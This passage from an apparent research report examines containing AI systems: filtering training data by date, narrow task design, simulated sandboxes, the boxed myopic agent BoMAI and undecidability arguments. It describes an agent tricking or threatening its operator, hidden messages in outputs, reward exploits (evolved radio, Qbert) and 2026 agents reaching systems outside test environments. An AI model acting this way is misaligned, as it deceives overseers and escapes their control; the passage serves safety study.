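In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents containing phrases from later periods. Even so, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version could identify the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. The larger model can also give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

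Later knowledge can enter the training text when a library records the wrong date for a modern book, or when an old book carries a modern introduction or footnotes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". For their own model, TypewriterLM, they removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, but they describe complete removal as difficult.

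Both groups tested their models by measuring how surprising they found descriptions of historical events. The measure is the same logarithmic penalty that System A pays, divided by the length of the text:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

Levine and colleagues measured average surprise on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the New York Times. It rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old text showed higher surprise for events after their cutoff, while surprise stayed fairly level throughout for Llama 3.1, a modern model.

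An average like this can show that a filter works on the whole but can easily miss a few leaked facts. For example, Talkie's surprise rose after 1930 even though the model had learned about the United Nations. New vocabulary also makes later events harder to predict, whether or not facts about them leaked into training. Luo and colleagues therefore added a direct test, in which a model has to explain an event and give its year. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is strong evidence that later knowledge got into training.

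Teaching such a model to hold a conversation can also expose it to modern knowledge, since the usual training examples come from modern people or modern AI systems. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette books, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge the answers. After this stage, the smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers built from the words of a pre-1913 passage, plus common words such as "the". They still had Claude write the questions for their first 1,000 examples, which people then checked.

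Training only on old text makes a model considerably less capable. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43 per cent correctly and talkie 56 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for Qwen3, a modern model with 4 billion parameters. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a model whose training text ends in 1930 cannot know later science. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web pages, with the same design and computing power. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between talkie and its twin.

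Poor scanning probably explains some of the rest. In their tests, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable substitute for keeping that knowledge out of training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) surveys attempts to do this in economic forecasting, where a model that remembers the outcome can appear to predict it. Models recall past economic figures even when told to respect an earlier cutoff date, and Li and colleagues found a 52 per cent gap between instructed and true ignorance. According to the survey, models also memorise more of their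 training data as they grow and when passages are repeated, so a few leaked documents may matter more in a larger model.

### Exclusion in the three example systems

System B is the easiest case because its designers start with no human data, so they have nothing to filter out and no archive that could contain a misdated document. In Go, starting this way did not weaken play. AlphaGo Zero outplayed AlphaGo Master, whose training began with human games, but it needed enough computation to play millions of games.

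A little information about people can still reach System B through its designers' choices. They could remove most of it by choosing between versions only by how well each plays against other programs. Training without human data weakens play much more in games that need cooperation, such as Diplomacy, where the agent trained that way did far worse than the two that had learned from human games.

Knowledge of people cannot be kept out of System A's training entirely, because its task is to predict people. Removing names, ratings, clocks and dates from the records is easy, but Karvonen's networks never received any of these and still developed an internal pattern that varied with playing strength. Giving the system one position at a time would prevent it from judging a player by earlier moves, though Kumar S's results suggest that this would lower its accuracy by about 5 percentage points.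 The system would still learn which mistakes people tend to make in a given position, because its training rewards predicting them.

If a system that predicts human chess moves were trained on games between engines instead of human games, it would predict engines. Using games played by Maia, a chess engine that imitates people, would bring human habits back into the data.

Keeping knowledge of people out of System C's training would defeat part of its purpose. If it trained against weakened engines, it would learn to punish blunders in general but not to set the traps that catch people in particular. Nobody appears to have measured how many fewer games it would win against people as a result.

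It is also harder to keep knowledge of people from System C, because it meets people whenever it plays. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use facts supplied in a prompt even when those facts were absent from their training, and a capable game-playing system might likewise learn about an opponent during a game. Its designers could stop all training before it plays anyone and erase its memory after each game. It could then learn only what one opponent reveals in one game, and would have to start again in the next game.

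## Can a capable system be confined to a narrow world and still be useful?

A system that learned nothing about people in training can still learn about them in use. Keeping it in a narrow world depends on what information enters it, what leaves it and what it is rewarded for. All three are harder to control once people use the system. They have to give it facts about the world to pose a real problem, and they have to act on its answers to benefit from them.

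### A Go player, AlphaFold and a city planner

The pressure varies greatly between tasks. The table compares a Go program trained by self-play, the protein program AlphaFold, and a system that plans public transport, like the one Kumar and Garrabrant imagined.

| | Go player | AlphaFold | City planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters during use | The opponent's moves | The make-up of a protein | Maps, budgets and records of how people travel |
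| What leaves | One move at a time | A predicted shape | A plan for officials to carry out |
| What decides the reward | The rules | Shapes that laboratories have already measured | Officials' approval, or results years later |

A Go program can place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, so each move carries at most log₂ 362, or about 8.5 bits. If the program plays only against itself, it receives no information about people during play. Games against people give it a little, but it does not retain this information if training has ended and it keeps no memory between games.

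AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, so a sequence of 300 takes at most 300 × log₂ 20, or about 1,300 bits, to describe. Nearly all of that information concerns a molecule, though the choice of protein may hint faintly at what the user is studying. In training, AlphaFold was scored on how closely its predictions matched measured shapes. Its predictions could not change measurements that laboratories had already made, so training did not reward influencing anyone.

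If developers used the system's predictions to decide which proteins to measure next, then trained it on the results, its predictions would affect its future training data. The system could exploit this only if it planned ahead across rounds of training, which ordinary training on measured protein shapes does not reward.

AlphaFold's answers can still have large effects outside biology. A company might develop a drug from a predicted protein shape, and the drug might change thousands of lives. But AlphaFold's knowledge is too narrow for it to choose its answers in order to bring about those effects.

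The city-planning system is much harder to confine. Its engineers can test it on imaginary cities, but once it works on a real one, it receives data on where people live, when they work and what they will pay for a ticket. Officials then build what the system recommends, and the next year's travel records show how people responded. If the system receives those records, it can learn from the effects of its own recommendations, which a system trained only on recorded chess games cannot do.

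The engineers could restrict the planner's output. If it only chose from a list of 1,000 plans, each answer would carry about 10 bits, while a one-megabyte written plan could carry 8 million. The restriction leaves little room for a hidden message, but it doesn't make the answer less consequential, since one bit can decide whether a city builds a railway. Someone else would also have to do most of the work, which is writing the 1,000 plans.

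### Simulated worlds

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposes a different kind of isolation in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. Developers would raise small societies of AI agents inside simulated worlds and see whether the agents come to care about each other. The agents would have no access to our world and would not know they were in a simulation. Almost all information would flow outward, to human judges who could read the agents' thoughts and watch their behaviour.

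In the most demanding test, one agent gains complete power over its world at the end of a simulated history, perhaps through magic. It must then either give up its own life to bring all the other agents back to life and give them power, or rule forever without them. Cannell also suggests copying the losing agents out of several such worlds and asking which winner's world they would rather live in.

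The secrecy is meant to stop an agent from behaving well just to please its judges, which it cannot do if it doesn't know they exist. Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep a system ignorant of the people who approve its designs for much the same reason.

Human judgement could still reach the agents indirectly. Cannell says the agents cannot learn from the judges' scores because they never see them, but developers would use those scores to choose which designs to improve. As with transit designs, each choice passes on a few bits about the judges' taste, and many generations of choices could pass on a lot. Cannell also wants to train narrow AI helpers to predict the judges' ratings. Those helpers would model people by design, so developers would have to keep them well away from the agents.

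Making the simulated world realistic involves a harder trade-off. Systems in a simple world may not develop the abilities that developers want to test, or may never face the temptations that matter in ours. A richer world gives its inhabitants more clues about its makers and contains more software that could go wrong. Cannell himself expects human-level AI to grow up in human culture, learning human languages and knowledge. Simulated societies that included all that would contain a great deal of data about people, even if no file mentioned the world outside.

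Computing power limits realism too. Cannell estimates that early human-level AI will need between 100 and 1,000 high-end graphics processors. A cluster of 1,000 could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents shared most of their skills and memories. Because they would be so alike, the simulation would be a poor test of how an agent treats those who differ from it.

Even a perfect simulation isolates an agent only during the test. To help with a real disease or a real city, the agent must learn that our world exists, and probably that its old one was an experiment. The test cannot show how the agent will respond to learning this, because the test kept it from the agent. Cannell's proposal is therefore a way to choose an agent before release, but it does not keep the agent in a narrow world once people start to use it.

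### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a system that can learn about the outside world but is designed to have no incentive to affect it. BoMAI exists only as mathematics.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each *episode* has a fixed number of steps, m. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is 0. A new episode begins only when an operator starts one and the door locks again.

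BoMAI picks the actions that maximise its expected reward for the rest of the current episode. At step j this is

V = E[r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)]

where r is the reward at each step. By the time the operator walks out with BoMAI's advice, all these rewards are in the past. A plan to gain money or power outside the room would come too late to add anything to V.

BoMAI weighs candidate programs that might describe its environment much as Solomonoff induction does, but it plans with only the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that BoMAI can learn from the results. The chance of this happening is

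p = min(1, η·IG)

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from the mentor's episode and η is a constant. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor takes over less and less often, and that in the long run BoMAI collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are both among the candidates.

A safety argument must also show that BoMAI will predict no gain in reward from plans that involve the outside world. BoMAI could model its reward as either the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. But under the second, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the stored number.

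This is a problem for Spies's argument that a system will try to affect the outside world only if its training rewarded such effects. BoMAI's experience includes no reward for them, but it also gives no evidence that they would go unrewarded.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory use. During an episode, each candidate program must work out the rewards on a scratchpad of ℓ cells. Between episodes it has unlimited memory. Its starting weight is proportional to

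β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

so programs with larger scratchpads start at a disadvantage. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can leave outside events until later. One in which outside events change the current rewards has to track those events on its scratchpad. Suppose that takes 100 extra cells. With β at 0.9, the program starts with about one 38,000th of the weight it would otherwise have, and with β at 0.5, about one 10³⁰th.

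A description is called *benign* if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions caused. The probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign descriptions provably approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate description that is not benign needs more memory than the true description. This is plausible, since modelling the room and the outside world seems harder than modelling the room alone. But a program might save a few memory cells by describing the room slightly less exactly and use them to model the outside world. The assumption concerns only very accurate programs, which limits such savings, but nobody has proved it. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that among above-median programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment, though those environments were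 far simpler than a room containing a person.

The proof also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe, and a stronger penalty can delay that point. If a crude description needs 900 fewer cells than the true one, then, other things being equal, it starts 137 bits ahead when β is 0.9 and 900 bits ahead when β is 0.5. The true description has to make up that lead through better predictions. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans outside. A later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal claims about this period. No one could actually run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

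BoMAI's containment depends on the room's seal and the reward, and the design does nothing to keep the agent ignorant of people. The agent's reward comes from a person, so an accurate description of the room has to include how that person reacts. Cohen and colleagues also say that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without observing it directly.

The short horizon also limits what BoMAI is good for. The operator has to decide the reward before leaving the room, so they can reward a transit plan only for looking good. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI would aim to convince the operator and would be correct only as far as the operator could tell. They suggest that operators learn from each failure and, in later episodes, ask BoMAI for the best argument against a new proposal. This helps with faults that someone eventually discovers, which for a railway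 may be after the city has built it.

They also consider that BoMAI could demand a high reward and threaten to cause damage outside if it did not get one. It can act outside only through the operator, however, who could respond to a threat by leaving and doing nothing. That answer is sound, but an operator who does nothing also gives up the advice they entered the room to get.

### What computability theory rules out

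Some critics claim that containment faces a more basic obstacle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Their proof, which also appears in a 2016 version of the paper, builds on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

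Suppose someone had a checker, Harm, that always gave the right answer about harm. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. Running T by itself harms nobody, and the harmful step comes only if T stops. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true exactly when T stops on I

The checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

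The result from Alfonseca and colleagues concerns a checker that must be right about every program, which means letting every harmless program run as well as blocking every harmful one. Engineers could settle for a checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program safe. This checker would never approve a harmful program, though it would reject some harmless ones.

Particular programs can be easy to check even when the general problem has no solution. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver", although they use it to show how hard such problems are. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, but by 2016 mathematicians had found them for the simplest machines, those with up to four working states.

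The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and a Go network is far more restricted. It has a fixed number of layers, so each calculation always finishes, and the surrounding software can refuse any output that is not a legal move. An engineer can therefore prove, without solving the halting problem, that the program will only produce legal moves. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues more generally that the theorem does not preclude practical safety work. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models. They note that developers could build systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and they recommend requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps.

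Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Formal proofs work for highly restricted software, such as programs that schedule trains, but they expect a superintelligence to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as input. They doubt that a more limited machine could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is the same conflict between isolation and usefulness, and the argument applies more strongly to the city planner than to the Go player.

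The planner's main difficulty is probably defining harm, not undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone has already stated in a programming language what counts as preventing harm. Nobody can do that for a transit plan, which may help one neighbourhood and ruin another.

### A circuit and a video game

In the undecidability proof, running T counts as harmless because an abstract computer, unlike a physical one, is separate from the world. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an electronic oscillator. The goal was an electrical signal that rose and fell steadily 25,000 times a second. A search program controlled the switches that connected ten transistors on a real circuit board. It tested many arrangements, kept the best and combined them to make new ones.

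Random circuits almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search a starting point. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used metal tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. These signals were steady enough to pass the two-millisecond test. Another circuit stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring workbench.

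Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulated circuit can respond only to influences the experimenter has included. This is a reason to train a system inside a simulated world. But software can also contain features that nobody meant to include, as Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found with the Atari game Qbert in *Back to Basics*.

They trained networks to play from the images on the screen. In each round, they made 798 copies of the current network, added a random change ε_i to the parameters θ of each, and let every copy play. They then moved the network towards the changes that had scored best:

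θ_new = θ + σ·Σ w_i·ε_i

The sum covers the 50 best copies, the weights w_i are larger for copies with higher scores, and σ sets the size of the changes. One resulting network finished the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million points, but the game did not move on to the next level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The trick was unreliable, since the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games.

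Neither search needed a model of people, even though people had built the computers and written the game. Each search only had to try variations and keep the ones that scored well. A circuit could score by amplifying a signal without any information about its source, and a network could repeat jumps that earned points without representing a programmer's mistake. Leaving people out of the training data would therefore not have prevented either result.

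Each search could still use only features that its trial runs happened to touch and that immediately raised the score. The Qbert network gained points only within the game, and the circuit received signals, but its score didn't depend on sending any. In 2026, some general-purpose AI agents went further and reached computer systems outside the environments where developers were testing them.

### Can narrow systems compete?

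Containment has little practical value if developers abandon narrow systems for general ones. In chess, narrow systems still do very well for their size. In tests that Monroe and colleagues published in 2026, even the smallest Maia-3 predicted human moves better than the far larger GPT-3.5. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the newest general models might do better.

The largest Maia-3 also did better on fast games than Siu and Istead's combined system of the same year, which uses a language model's descriptions of the players. The two systems differ in design and training data, so the language model may still have helped the combined system, but a narrow system evidently did not need one to perform better.

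Chess suits narrow systems because the rules are exact and data are plentiful. A self-play program can practise as much as its computers allow, with a clear result at the end of every game. Few scientific problems allow this kind of practice. AlphaFold could instead learn from protein structures that laboratories had measured, but many fields have no comparable collection. A general system can learn methods of reasoning from human writing, while a system without access to that writing would have to discover them through a long search that needs a lot of computing power.

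The effect of leaving material out of a language model's training data varies widely. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out one dangerous subject, and their models lost no unrelated abilities. Levine and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on text from before 1931, and it was clearly weaker than its modern counterpart, though partly because the text was poorly scanned. A developer who wants a capable scientific system without knowledge of people would have to remove far more text than O'Brien and colleagues did, because nearly all writing reveals something about its author.

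Narrow systems may therefore remain in use mainly as parts of larger ones. A general planner could turn a timetabling problem into a list of journeys, costs and limits, then pass it to a narrow program that finds the cheapest solution. The narrow program would need no information about who the passengers are, and engineers could check its answer against the stated limits. Its advantages would have to be speed, cost and reliability. The general planner would still need information about people, because it would decide which journeys to include and how much an hour of someone's time is worth.
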